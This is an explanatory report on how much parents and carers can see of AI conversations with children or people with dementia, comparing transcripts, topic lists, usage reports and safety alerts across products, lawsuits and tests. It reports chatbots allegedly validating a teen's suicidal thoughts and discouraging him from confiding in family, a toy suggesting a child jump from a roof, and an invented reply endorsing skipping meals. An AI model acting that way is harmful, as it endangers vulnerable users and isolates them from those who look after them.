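# What parents and carers should see of an AI's conversations with a child or a cognitively impaired adult

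## Who is watched, who watches, and what record exists

Children, and adults with dementia or another cognitive impairment, now talk to AI systems, often alone and sometimes every day. Most of them have someone responsible for their welfare, such as a parent, a relative, a care worker or, occasionally, a court-appointed guardian. That person usually hears none of the conversation, but the company that runs the system typically keeps a record of it. The system could show the responsible person every word, a list of subjects, an alert only when it detects danger, or nothing. Showing more may bring help sooner, but it also takes away privacy that a teenager or an old man may have good reason to want.

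Two invented people illustrate the range of the problem. The first is a 15-year-old who uses a general chatbot, the kind people use for homework and search, on her own phone. She began by asking it chemistry questions, and now she tells it most nights about a falling-out with her friends and about a boy her parents have never heard of. The second is a 78-year-old man with moderate dementia who lives in his own flat. He talks every day to a voice companion, an AI speaker that chats with him and reminds him about lunch. He tells it about his years at sea. His wife died six years ago, and several times a week he asks it where she is.

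Both are dependents. A dependent is a child, or an adult with a cognitive impairment, who cannot adequately oversee an AI system they use. A guardian is a parent or another person with recognised responsibility for a dependent. The girl's mother is a guardian, and so is the man's son, who lives abroad and holds a power of attorney, a document that authorises him to make decisions for his father. A carer looks after a dependent in practice, with or without legal authority to decide for them. The man's daughter is a carer. She comes every morning, sorts his tablets and set up the speaker. She knows the most about his days, but she has no legal authority and the weakest formal claim to read about them. In many families, one person is both guardian and carer.

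### How common the two cases are

Researchers have measured children's use of AI far better than use by people with dementia. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment of OpenAI's chatbot for 13- to 17-year-olds, cites the institute's 2026 census, which found that 67% of American children aged 9 to 17 have used an AI chatbot and 40% named ChatGPT as the AI they use most. That census, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), surveyed 1,204 children in March 2026. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 89% use AI in some form, and 39% of those users have discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. That is about a third of the age group, so the 15-year-old's habit is common.

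Her choice of product is ordinary too. In *Talking to machines*, Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 for Australia's online safety regulator. They distinguished AI assistants, marketed for tasks, from AI companions, marketed as friends or partners. About 78% had used an assistant and 8% a companion, but half of the assistant users had used one for personal or social reasons. A parent who looks out only for companion apps will therefore miss most of the confiding. The true figures may be higher, since the researchers recruited children through their parents and warn that some may have hidden their use.

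Estimates of AI use among older adults depend heavily on what the survey asks about. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 23% of Americans aged 65 and over had ever used a chatbot and 7% used one daily. Only 2% had turned to one for emotional support and 1% for companionship, but 24% had a smart speaker. A year earlier, the University of Michigan National Poll on Healthy Aging asked people aged 50 and over about AI they speak to as well as AI they type to. In that poll, 12% said they had used AI for social connection, and half had used a voice assistant in the past year. The Michigan sample is younger, so the two polls do not contradict each other, but much of the gap probably comes from smart speakers, which people may not think of as chatbots. Neither poll reports people with dementia separately, and someone at the 78-year-old's stage is unlikely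 to complete a survey, so these figures cannot show how many people like him there are.

### Why neither can do the overseeing

To oversee an AI system, a person has to notice when it is wrong or steering them, and then act, even if only by telling somebody.

For the first of these, children need to know that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones, but only 35% of those in the Common Sense Media census knew this, and just 10% were sure of it. Steering is harder to measure. In the Australian survey, 13% of users said that an assistant or companion had tried to control them in some way, a vague category that leaves out any influence the child did not notice. Attachment makes such influence even harder to notice. A quarter of the American children who had discussed their feelings with AI said they sometimes feel it understands them better than most people do, and 42% of daily users said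 a month without AI would be hard.

Most children in the same survey said they would go first to a person about feelings or personal problems, with 56% choosing a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. But a parent who relies on being told when something goes wrong will hear of only a minority of cases. Of the chatbot users, 17% had seen or read something they felt was not all right or not meant for their age. A third of that group told a trusted adult, such as a parent or teacher, about the latest occasion, and 53% did not.

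Half of the older adults in the University of Michigan National Poll on Healthy Aging were also not confident that they could spot incorrect information from AI. An earlier round of the poll, described in Becker's Hospital Review's *Older adults don't trust AI-generated health information*, found that people with fair or poor memory had more trouble finding accurate health information online. Because that finding concerns web searches and mild difficulties, it is only weak evidence about people with moderate dementia.

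His position follows more directly from his illness. Suppose the companion wrongly tells him on Tuesday morning that he has already taken his tablets. By the afternoon he may have forgotten the whole exchange, and then he cannot compare it with what the companion said on Monday or mention it to his daughter on Wednesday. A reminder that he is talking to a machine works only for as long as he remembers it. The girl can misjudge her chatbot badly and still give her mother a fair account of what it said, if she chooses to. For much of what the man and his companion say to each other, the record is the only account anyone will have.

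### What a conversation leaves behind

That record has several parts, and a guardian could in principle see any of them without the others.

| Part of the record | What it is | The 15-year-old | The 78-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text or audio | The words themselves; the full text or audio of both sides is a transcript | Everything she typed about the boy, and every reply | His voice, his hesitations, and perhaps his daughter talking in the background |
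| Stored memories | Facts the system keeps for use in later conversations | She has fallen out with her best friend | He was a ship's engineer; his wife's name |
| Classifier flags | Labels from a program that sorts messages by type or risk | Possible self-harm | Possible distress |
| Derived summaries | Short accounts that software writes from the text | "School, friendships, dating" | "Ships; asked about his wife" |
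| Usage times | When each conversation began and how long it lasted | Most nights after eleven | Nine short conversations before noon |

The raw text is evidence of what she typed. A transcript of speech is slightly less reliable, because speech recognition makes mistakes. Everything else except the usage times depends on a machine's judgement, which can be wrong or leave out the part that matters. For example, the summary "Asked about his wife" could equally describe a man reminiscing or a man who has just learned, for the fourth time that week, that she is dead.

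ChatGPT is an example of how much a provider can infer from ordinary use. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, memory is on by default in teen accounts, and the teen version includes classifiers. OpenAI also runs a model that estimates a user's age from the age of the account, times of activity, patterns of use, topics of conversation and the user's stated age, so the hour at which the girl writes can affect the estimate. The transcript and the account's classification can also disagree. The institute's testers opened accounts with adult ages and then told the chatbot that they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged this in its replies, but the accounts never switched to the teen version over many days of testing.

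### Provider, dependent and guardian

The provider has the widest access. Its software processes every message to answer it, and its classifiers may process the message again for safety. How long each part of the record is kept varies by product.

A dependent normally sees less. The girl can scroll back through her chats, but she has no comparable page for the flags on her account or the age a model has assigned to her. She may well know that the company has access to her chats, since 71% of children in the Common Sense Media census correctly believed that chatbots might use what people tell them for training. But she may not expect her mother to have access too. A rule that hides a conversation from her mother does not remove it from the company's servers. The 78-year-old may have less access than the girl. If his speaker has no screen and the companion's history is in an app on his daughter's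 phone, she can read his conversations but he cannot.

The guardian view is everything a system shows a guardian about the dependent's use. It usually depends on a linked account, a connection between the dependent's account and the guardian's that lets the guardian change settings or receive alerts. If a teenager's parent never links the accounts, ChatGPT still applies its teen protections but has no parent to notify. Many parents would have no reason to link accounts. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey in which 64% of parents did not know that their teenager had used generative AI.

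### The deaths behind the guardian tools

Guardian views for general chatbots are recent, and two deaths did much to prompt them. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024. According to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*, his mother, Megan Garcia, says he had a months-long emotional and sexual relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, and that she learned of it only after his death. She sued that October. *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026) says her lawyers repeatedly argued that the service had few if any ways to notify an adult about the frequency or content of the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen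 the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the filings, which covered several families' suits, contained no admission of liability.

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents filed a complaint against OpenAI on 26 August 2025. It alleges that the chatbot made him psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, according to a summary by their law firm, Edelson PC (2026). The same day, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). It introduced parental controls in September. The timing suggests that the suit at least sped up the controls, though OpenAI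 may already have been working on them.

The Raine case is still open. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists it among the ChatGPT cases in a single coordinated proceeding. In July there were about two dozen such suits, and lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more. Swift (2026) thought the litigation could last for years, in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. By 1 December there were 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, and so subject to the stricter rules of product liability, or a service, as OpenAI argues. Separately, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

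One of the 33 suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, announced the suit in October. Mathias had first used the AI for schoolwork and photo captions, and his father said of the family, "We were not worried." The complaints are allegations and cannot establish that a guardian view would have saved anyone, but they do give reason to doubt a design that relies on a suspicious parent to open a page. Garcia did not know about the conversations and the Habibs saw nothing to fear in them, so both families might well have left such a page unread.

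### Seeing and controlling

Companies often use the name "parental controls" for both monitoring, where a parent reviews what the child has done, and restriction, where a parent sets rules or uses software to enforce limits. Driscoll and colleagues take this distinction from earlier research on children's internet use. They found that providers' tools for AI chatbots are mainly coarse controls over whether, when and where a child can use AI. For instance, Google's Family Link lets a parent turn its Gemini chatbot on or off, and Apple's Screen Time can block the ChatGPT extension. These controls don't show a parent what the child said.

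OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) describes features for linked accounts that show the same imbalance, giving parents more control than information. A parent can set quiet hours, turn off voice mode, manage image generation and make new chats start in a tutoring mode. The parent receives a safety alert when the system flags something as dangerous, and a notice if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violent threats or acts of violence. The list includes no transcript or summary of topics.

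The deactivation notice shows how a restriction can also inform. The company restricts the child by closing the account, and its notice tells the parent that something serious happened. Time limits and content filters also inform, but only when they report back. A filter that lists its refusals shows the mother what the girl asked about, which she would not learn from a filter that refuses silently. If the man's companion switches off at ten and also reports that he tried to start a conversation at three in the morning on five nights that week, his daughter knows that he is not sleeping.

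## Full transcripts, summaries and lists of topics

Guardian views that cover ordinary conversation, and not only emergencies, take three main forms: transcripts, topic summaries and usage reports. A topic summary gives the subjects discussed without quoting the conversation, either as a short written account ("asked how to help a friend who is skipping meals") or as a list of labels ("Health"). A usage report omits the subjects too, and gives only details such as how long the dependent talked and, on some services, to which character.

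One form of access discloses more than another if a guardian could work out the second from the first. A full transcript with times discloses more than a summary, a list of topics or a total of minutes, because a guardian could produce all three from it. Audio discloses slightly more than text because it also carries tone and hesitation. A summary discloses more than a topic label, because it usually contains enough to choose the label, while nobody could learn about the friend and her meals from the label "Health".

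The usage report is harder to rank. It can show a mother that her daughter talked to a chatbot for three hours after midnight, which a list of topics leaves out, but it doesn't show what they talked about. It is reasonable to rank the usage report last, because it contains nothing the girl said, but some families will find the hours more worrying than the topics.

### Products that show the whole conversation

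Guardians can read full transcripts mostly in products built for young children. The American company Curio makes plush toys, mainly for children aged 3 to 12, that hold spoken conversations. The toy sends the child's speech to Curio's servers, which turn it into text. Curio deletes the audio after processing and keeps the text for 90 days, during which a parent can read all of it in Curio's app or delete it. A parent can also use the app to give the toy instructions, such as to talk more about dinosaurs. The child has no part in running the app.

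Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) tested three popular toys: Curio's Grem, a plush toy called Bondu, and a small robot called Miko 3. Grem and Bondu provide written transcripts, but Miko 3 does not, so the testers had to make their own recordings. They also found words missing, without explanation, from the transcripts that parents see. This is a serious fault because parents will assume the record is complete, and they could miss something as important as the name of a drug.

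Amazon gives parents both recordings and transcripts of a child's exchanges with Alexa, its voice assistant. Parents can review individual exchanges in the Alexa app or the privacy settings. According to Amazon, these include exchanges with Explore with Alexa, a feature of the newer Alexa+. In its account of family privacy, Amazon says it keeps children's recordings partly so that parents can listen to them. Parents decide how long it keeps them. In an older statement responding to a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, Amazon said parents could set this period, refuse storage altogether, and delete individual recordings and transcripts.

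Khanmigo is an AI tutor from the nonprofit Khan Academy. Khan Academy's *How do I view my child's Khanmigo chat history?* describes a parent's page that lists all the child's past conversations, with the full text of both sides and a red notice under any that the moderation software flagged. Khan Academy doesn't store pictures that the child uploads, so the parent sees an icon and a short description written by AI instead. Even this transcript is therefore partly a summary, and the description might leave out far more that matters from a photo of a bruise than from a photo of a maths problem.

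Khan Academy also tells every child with access that parents, and where relevant teachers, can see the history, according to its *What safety features does Khanmigo have?*. A child who knows that her father can read the transcript may ask only about schoolwork, and the transcript, though complete, will then show only what she was willing to let him see. PinwheelAsk, a children's chatbot that runs on any phone, gives parents similar access through an app or browser. Pinwheel's *Kid-friendly AI Chatbot* presents this access as a way for parents to clear up wrong or vague answers, which they can do only if they see the answers.

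The large general chatbots do not offer parents this access. A parent who links accounts with a teenager in ChatGPT cannot see the teenager's chat history, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. When a child under 13 first activates Gemini, Google emails the parent. After that, the parent gets no notices and cannot see how the child uses it, according to Kinzoo, which makes technology for children and so has an interest in the comparison. Children under 13 also cannot use Google's Keep Activity setting, which saves chats for older users, so there may be little history for a parent to read.

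A child's age therefore only partly explains how much a parent sees. The parent of a 10-year-old on Gemini sees less than the parent of a 15-year-old on Meta's assistant. How much a parent sees depends more on whether the company designed the product for children or opened an adult product to them.

Even if a provider withholds the transcript, a parent can read it on the child's phone or install other monitoring software. AirDroid sells an app that it says detects risky keywords in a child's conversations with Gemini and sends the parent an alert with some of the context. The parent then sees a fragment of the transcript, chosen because it contains an alarming word. AirDroid's description comes from an advertisement and is not evidence of how well the detection works.

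A transcript also helps little if nobody reads it. In a Common Sense Media poll, a third of parents whose children use AI toys were unsure whether the toy had ever said something inappropriate. Some of those toys offer no transcript, but Grem and Bondu do, and both were popular, so some of the parents could probably have checked. A child who chats every day produces more text than most parents will read.

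Pinwheel lets parents read the text messages a child exchanges with other people on its phones. Pinwheel's *Quickly Understand Your Child's Text Conversations With Our New AI Tool* describes a button that summarises the last 20, 50 or 100 messages, giving the overall tone, the main topics and any patterns that might need attention. Parents can still read the messages themselves, so the summary saves them time but gives the child no extra privacy.

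### Meta's list of topics

Meta uses a topic summary to inform parents about a teenager's AI conversations without showing them the words. It announced the plan in October 2025 and launched it in April 2026 in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and Brazil. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* describes an Insights tab for parents who supervise a teenager's account on Facebook, Messenger or Instagram. The tab shows the topics the teenager has raised with Meta AI, the company's assistant, in that app over the past week.

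Meta's help page *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* gives the fullest account of the rules. Software sorts the teenager's messages into 16 broad topics, including Academics, Vehicles, Relationships and Spirituality. The parent sees at most ten of these topics at a time, covering the last seven days, and never sees the messages or the assistant's replies. The teenager can see the same list, which is a merit because it lets her know what her parent sees.

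In Meta's examples, a question about photosynthesis appears as Academics, a request for an easy after-school snack as Lifestyle, and a message asking how to comfort a friend whose siblings ignore him as Relationships. Messages that are very short or lack context may not produce a topic, and the parent may then see only "No topics available yet". A teenager who types in fragments could therefore use the assistant a lot with almost none of it appearing on the parent's page.

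Parents can tap a topic to see its sub-topics, but Meta explains on its help page that raising any one sub-topic brings up the main topic and all its possible sub-topics. Health and Well-being, for example, covers physical health, emotional health, healthcare, and substance use and recovery. If a girl asks how to treat a sprained ankle, all four will appear. Her father learns nothing more by tapping, and if he doesn't know the rule, he may think she asked about drugs.

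The list includes questions that the assistant refused to answer. Meta designed the assistant not to discuss suicide, eating disorders, or romantic and sexual matters with teenagers, and to direct them to help where appropriate. Including refused questions makes sense because they are often the ones a parent would most want to hear about. But the parent sees no replies, so they can't tell whether the assistant refused or gave a long and helpful answer. For suicide and self-harm, Meta has also developed alerts to parents, which ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026) covered in July.

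The first version covered the assistant only inside Meta's social apps. Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026) reports that the company extended the list of topics to the separate Meta AI app on 5 October 2026. Parents can also move a teenager from the default 13+ setting to one called Limited Content, which allows a narrower range of conversations. *Meta AIの10代向け保護者機能、日本でも開始。質問トピックやコンテンツを管理可能に* (2026), from the Japanese technology site CoRRiENTE, reports that the release was worldwide. Parents still could not see the text of conversations.

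The list does not cover Meta's AI characters, which play a personality and invite longer relationships than an assistant does, because teenagers can no longer use them. Meta announced in an update to *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) that it was pausing teenagers' access worldwide while it built a new version, and promised that parental controls would apply to that version. A list of sixteen broad topics would suit the new version badly, because the parents of a teenager who confides in one character for a month might see only the word "Relationships" every week.

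### Character.AI's weekly email

Character.AI, the service that Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, introduced a feature called Parental Insights in March 2025. It sent parents a weekly email listing their teenager's average daily time on the service, the characters the teenager used most, and the time spent with each. Axios reported in *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* that the email left out the contents of the chats and that the teenager had to sign up and enter the parent's address. A teenager who was hiding a relationship with a chatbot therefore had good reason not to sign up.

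In *Character.AI's New Parental Controls Are Comically Easy for Kids to Bypass*, Dupré tested the feature with a decoy teenager's account. The parent got a notice when the "teen" switched the emails off, but got no immediate notice when the "teen" signed out and signed in to a new account without the feature. Opening the new account took little more than a working email address, and the service relied on users to give their true age.

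Dupré also doubted that characters' names would help parents much. Some names were plainly alarming, and it would be useful for parents to see those. But users described having intimate conversations with harmless-looking cartoon characters, and even with inanimate objects, which then made sexual advances. The two lawsuits against the company at the time described explicit talk of self-harm with characters borrowed from anime and television. A mother who read that her son had spent nine hours with a cartoon hero would probably have thought it childish, not dangerous.

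Hours of use were more informative. Julia Freeland Fisher, an education researcher at the Clayton Christensen Institute, told Axios that seeing heavy use could help parents, since an OpenAI study had found worse effects on emotional well-being among heavy users. This is a correlation, and lonely people may use chatbots more, but a parent would also want to know if their child was lonely.

Parental Insights soon lost most of its purpose, because Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. The weekly email had measured those conversations.

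### One conversation, four views

An invented conversation shows how differently transcripts, summaries and lists of topics can work. Late one evening, the 15-year-old spends nine minutes talking to a general chatbot. She types that her friend Maya has stopped eating lunch and keeps giving it away, and asks whether she should tell Maya's mother. The chatbot suggests that she tell Maya in private that she is worried, without mentioning weight, and talk to the school nurse. The girl answers that Maya would never forgive her, then asks, "is it bad if i skip lunch too so she doesnt feel weird?" The chatbot replies, "That's a really caring way to support her. Just have a big breakfast."

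| What her mother receives | What she learns | What she cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript | Both questions, Maya's name, the good advice and the bad advice | Whether her daughter then skipped lunch |
| "She asked how to help a friend who isn't eating, and the chatbot suggested the school nurse." | The subject, that it concerns a friend, and the first piece of advice | That her daughter asked about skipping meals herself and the chatbot encouraged it |
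| "Health and Well-being" | The broad area | Whose health, what the problem is, and anything the chatbot replied |
| "Nine minutes" | That her daughter used the chatbot briefly | What any of it was about |

The transcript is the only one of the four that contains the bad advice, and a mother who reads it can correct that advice. But she might mistake the question about skipping lunch for the start of an eating disorder, when her daughter meant to skip it for a day or two as a clumsy show of loyalty. She might decide that "Maya" is really her daughter. She also learns private information about the health of another family's child, without that child's consent.

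Everything in the one-sentence summary is true, but it would reassure her when she has reason to worry. Software that has to reduce a conversation to a sentence will tend to keep the main subject and drop asides, and in this conversation the aside was the part that mattered.

The label could mislead the girl's mother. On Meta's list, Health and Well-being includes substance use and recovery but not food. The nine-minute conversation could also appear under Lifestyle, which covers food and drink, or Relationships, which can include a worry about a friend. The time count is even less useful. If the girl had spent two hours on chemistry the night before, her mother would have asked about that night instead.

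### Whether a summary is a fair compromise

A topic summary has some merit as a compromise between privacy and oversight, but it works much less well for safety, and it sometimes gives less privacy than it appears to. Companies might choose it because it keeps a teenager's exact words private, gives her parents some idea of what she talks about, and saves anyone from having to read 40 pages of chat.

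Showing a parent only the topic of a conversation can harm a child more than showing the full conversation would. Meta's Relationships topic includes couples, relationship struggles and self-identity, and the message about the friend's siblings would fall under all three. A suspicious father who reads "self-identity" may draw a conclusion about his son that the transcript, though embarrassing to hand over, would have disproved. With only the list, the boy has to either accept the suspicion or show his father the chat and lose the privacy the list was meant to protect.

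A topic summary usually also leaves out what the AI said, which is the source of much of the danger. Driscoll and colleagues interviewed 24 parents and found that some worries began with what the child asked and others with how the chatbot responded. Meta's list of topics can help only with the first kind. Common Sense Media's toy tests include a clear example of the second. Using an account with a stated age of 8, a tester told Miko 3 that she liked jumping from her bunk and asked where else she could jump from. The robot suggested a tree, a bench, her roof or a window, and told her to be safe. A topic list could accurately label that exchange "Play" or "Exercise" without showing what the robot suggested. The complaint over Adam Raine's death likewise concerns what ChatGPT allegedly told him, which a list of his topics would not have included.

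A written summary that covered the AI's replies would be more useful, but it would also disclose more and depend more on the software that wrote it.

There is little evidence on how often such software gets things wrong, but what exists is not reassuring. Common Sense Media's testers compared their conversations with the toys Bondu and Grem to the highlights in the parents' apps, and found that the highlights did not reflect the range of topics discussed, even after more use. They also judged the toys' claims about a child's interests and emotional state unreliable. A run of questions about dinosaurs might mean a deep interest, or only that the toy had answered such questions well before. The testers were adults using test accounts on a few toys, and they did not publish an error rate. A letter from Senator Blackburn's office to the maker of the Miko robot cites an investigation by the consumer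 group PIRG that found the robot's parental controls gave parents misleading information.

Neither Meta's announcement nor its help page gives an error rate for the topic labels. The rate would have to be very low to keep wrong topics off the list, because one message is enough to add a topic, which can then stay for seven days. Suppose the software mislabels only one message in 50 and a teenager sends 100 messages in a week. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong label is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Some errors would repeat topics already on the list and do no harm, but others would leave a parent wondering about a topic, such as "Spirituality", that the teenager had not raised.

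Parents who use Pinwheel can check a doubtful summary against the messages, but parents who use Meta's tool cannot, because it protects the teenager's privacy by showing them only a summary. Only the teenager can spot a mistake in it, since she sees the same summary and knows what she asked, but she then has to persuade her parents that the software is wrong.

Meta says parents should use the list of topics to start a conversation and should not treat it as evidence. With the Cyberbullying Research Center, it wrote eleven questions for parents to ask, such as "I noticed you've been looking into [topic] lately", followed by an invitation to say what prompted it. Meta concedes in the guidance that the categories are broad and do not reveal what the teenager asked. It advises parents to look at the list together with the teenager and not to react with alarm. On this view the vagueness is deliberate,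 because a parent who sees only a topic, rather than the transcript, has to ask about it, and the teenager decides how much to tell.

This is the best argument for lists of topics, and it is probably right for many families. The 15-year-old's mother could see "Health and Well-being", ask about it in the car and hear about Maya within five minutes. She might even hear about the lunches. But this works only if the parent opens the page, asks kindly and takes the answer calmly, and the teenager is willing to talk. Meta reports that the number of American teenagers under supervision more than doubled in a year. More parents therefore have access to the list, but the figure doesn't show whether any of them talked to their teenager about it.

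The argument also holds only if the dependent can remember the conversation. If the 78-year-old's daughter saw "Family" on a list of topics from his voice companion, asking him about it would probably tell her little, and she would need the transcript.

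## Safety alerts and how often they fail

With safety alerts, what a dependent says to the AI stays private unless the system judges that someone may come to serious harm. A parent therefore learns something about danger but nothing about ordinary conversation, whereas a list of topics would show her a little about everything her child discusses. Under this rule, the 15-year-old could talk about the boy all year without her mother learning of it, but her mother would be alerted if she began to talk about killing herself.

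Companies can't apply that rule perfectly. Their software has to pick out a few dangerous conversations from millions of harmless ones, and it makes two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is an alert sent when there is no real danger, which needlessly frightens a parent and reveals part of a private conversation. A missed case is a real danger that triggers no alert. More sensitive software usually misses fewer cases but raises more false alarms, so a company that offers alerts has to decide how many of each it will accept.

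### How ChatGPT's alerts work

ChatGPT sends alerts only to a parent with a linked account. Either the parent or the teenager can invite the other by email address or phone number, and the other has to accept. Each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time, so if the 15-year-old's parents were separated, only one of them could receive alerts about her. Alerts are on by default in linked accounts, although OpenAI warns that they may take up to a few hours to become active after linking.

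Software looks for signs in a teenager's messages that she may be thinking of harming herself, and a person decides whether any it finds are serious. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes a small team of specially trained reviewers. If they see signs of acute distress, the company contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that the reviewers are full-time employees who see all flagged content before a parent hears of it, and that the company aims to notify the parent within an hour of the message.

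The parent receives a brief description of the type of concern and, when available, suggestions for support. OpenAI's support staff cannot give her the conversation, even if she asks.

A teenager can unlink her account from her parent's at any time, which stops the alerts and sends the parent a notice. A girl who is planning to hurt herself has an obvious motive to unlink, but the notice at least gives her parent a reason to ask why. If she could not undo the link, she could easily avoid it by opening a second account with an adult's age, and her parent would hear nothing about it. Semafor makes the more general point that teenagers have little incentive to give their real ages or connect a parent in the first place.

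OpenAI also ends the link when it identifies the account holder as 18 or over. Adults can use a separate, optional feature called Trusted Contact.

### From self-harm to violence and eating disorders

When the alerts began in September 2025, they covered only self-harm. OpenAI added notices about accounts banned for violent activity in July 2026. According to an update in *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of the original announcement, OpenAI intends these notices to be narrow and to exclude fiction, gaming, discussion of news or politics, general anger and abstract questions.

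Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* reports that OpenAI had banned the account of the suspect in a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, without telling the authorities, and that its chief executive later apologised. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company now notifies police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others.

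Parents get the notice about a ban only after the company has decided to close the child's account. If a child's messages worry the reviewers but do not break the rules, the account stays open and the parents hear nothing. The notice is also easy to overlook. In OpenAI's example, the parent first sees only that there is an "important update" about the child's account, and has to tap to learn that it concerns violence.

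OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on 18 August, announced alerts about eating disorders. The alerts did not go live until 10 September, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute, and OpenAI did not tell parents when they did. For more than three weeks, a parent who had read the announcement could have believed the alerts were already working. They still cover only ordinary chats, not Work or Codex, the parts of the product for longer tasks and programming.

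There is a good case for including eating disorders in safety alerts. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Engadget that one of the most effective treatments for adolescents relies on parents to help restore the child's weight, and that fewer than 20% of people with an eating disorder report ever being treated for it. She acknowledged that some parents are unhelpful or part of the problem.

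But the threshold for an alert is much harder to set. Fitzsimmons-Craft also cited a 2023 meta-analysis in which 22% of children and adolescents screened positive for disordered eating. If a positive screen were enough, more than one parent in five would get an alert. OpenAI plainly intends something narrower, but when Engadget asked for examples, the company said only that any conversation indicating possible "serious self-harm" could trigger an alert. A parent can't tell from this whether a child's mention of skipping lunch would count.

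### The Youth AI Safety Institute's test

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested the alerts in two ways between July and September 2026. In one, testers opened more than a dozen free accounts with teenage ages and no history, and linked each to a parent's account before any conversation began. They then played four invented teenagers: a 14-year-old who wanted to end her life, a 13-year-old who cut herself, a 17-year-old who was restricting her food after residential treatment, and a 16-year-old who made herself vomit. Conversations lasted from under five minutes to 45 minutes, and up to an hour for two of the characters. The testers made explicit disclosures from the first few exchanges of every conversation, but no parent account received an alert.

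In the other test, the Institute ran its standard mental-health prompts for weeks on accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a professional.

| Test | Prompts | Judged to warrant a crisis resource | Alerts | When they arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
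| One account, before ChatGPT for Teens | 990 | 541 | 2 | Three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
| One account, after ChatGPT for Teens | 450 | 251 | 2 | Each within the hour |
| More than a dozen new accounts | Conversations of up to an hour | Explicit disclosures throughout | 0 | Never |

One of the two alerts after the launch concerned suicide and self-harm, and the other concerned disordered eating. Neither included the time of the conversation that triggered it. The testers continued discussing the same subjects, but no further alerts came.

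The alerts seem to have become faster. Robbie Torney, who leads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, told Engadget that in November 2025 the organization waited from 24 to more than 48 hours for alerts and sometimes received none. But this trend is based on only a handful of messages. The Institute also warns that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between its two rounds of testing, so the improvement may have nothing to do with the teen version.

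Before publication, OpenAI told the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts, and it updated a help page to reflect this. A spokesperson later said that the company uses this time to check the parent's identity and that the delay does not apply to each alert (Tech Times UK, *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026). The Institute checked its records, found that some of the new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and stood by its findings.

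OpenAI's reply is a fair answer for the accounts in the first group but not for the others, so how much of the result stands depends on how many others there were. Any eating-disorder conversations the testers held before 10 September must also be excluded, because alerts for eating disorders did not yet exist. The delay still matters, because a mother who finds something frightening and links the accounts that evening may get no alerts during the hours when she most wants them.

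The Institute goes further and concludes that alerts depend on a history of troubling conversations, not on how severe any one of them is. If so, a girl who has used ChatGPT for two years of chemistry homework and then writes one night that she wants to die is no more likely to trigger an alert than a new user. That would be a serious design flaw, and the results are consistent with it. But the accounts that produced alerts also differed from the new ones in other ways. They were paid rather than free, and had been linked for much longer. To separate these explanations, testers could link several paid and several free accounts, use them for ordinary homework for a fortnight, and then make a single explicit disclosure on each.

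Other products respond much faster. In Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*, researchers simulated crises on two apps that schools provide, Alongside and Sonar, and a person phoned the test account's guardian within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. On Sonar, teenagers talk to a human coach assisted by AI, while Alongside connects its chatbot to the school's support staff, according to CNBC's *Some AI mental health apps are harmful for kids, says report*. Both apps sometimes missed signs of eating disorders.

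Besides being faster, a phone call lets the caller know that the parent has got the message. An email sent at one in the morning may sit unread until breakfast. Expecting exactly the same of ChatGPT would be unfair, since it has more than a billion weekly users and no school supporting it, and the Institute accepts some difference. Still, OpenAI could phone parents in the few cases its reviewers judge most urgent.

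### Why two alerts in 450 prompts is not a detection rate

The psychiatrists judged that 199 of the 450 prompts did not need even a crisis resource, so nobody should want an alert for those. This is one reason why the 0.4% implied by the Tech Times UK headline (two out of 450) is a poor measure of how many dangerous messages ChatGPT catches.

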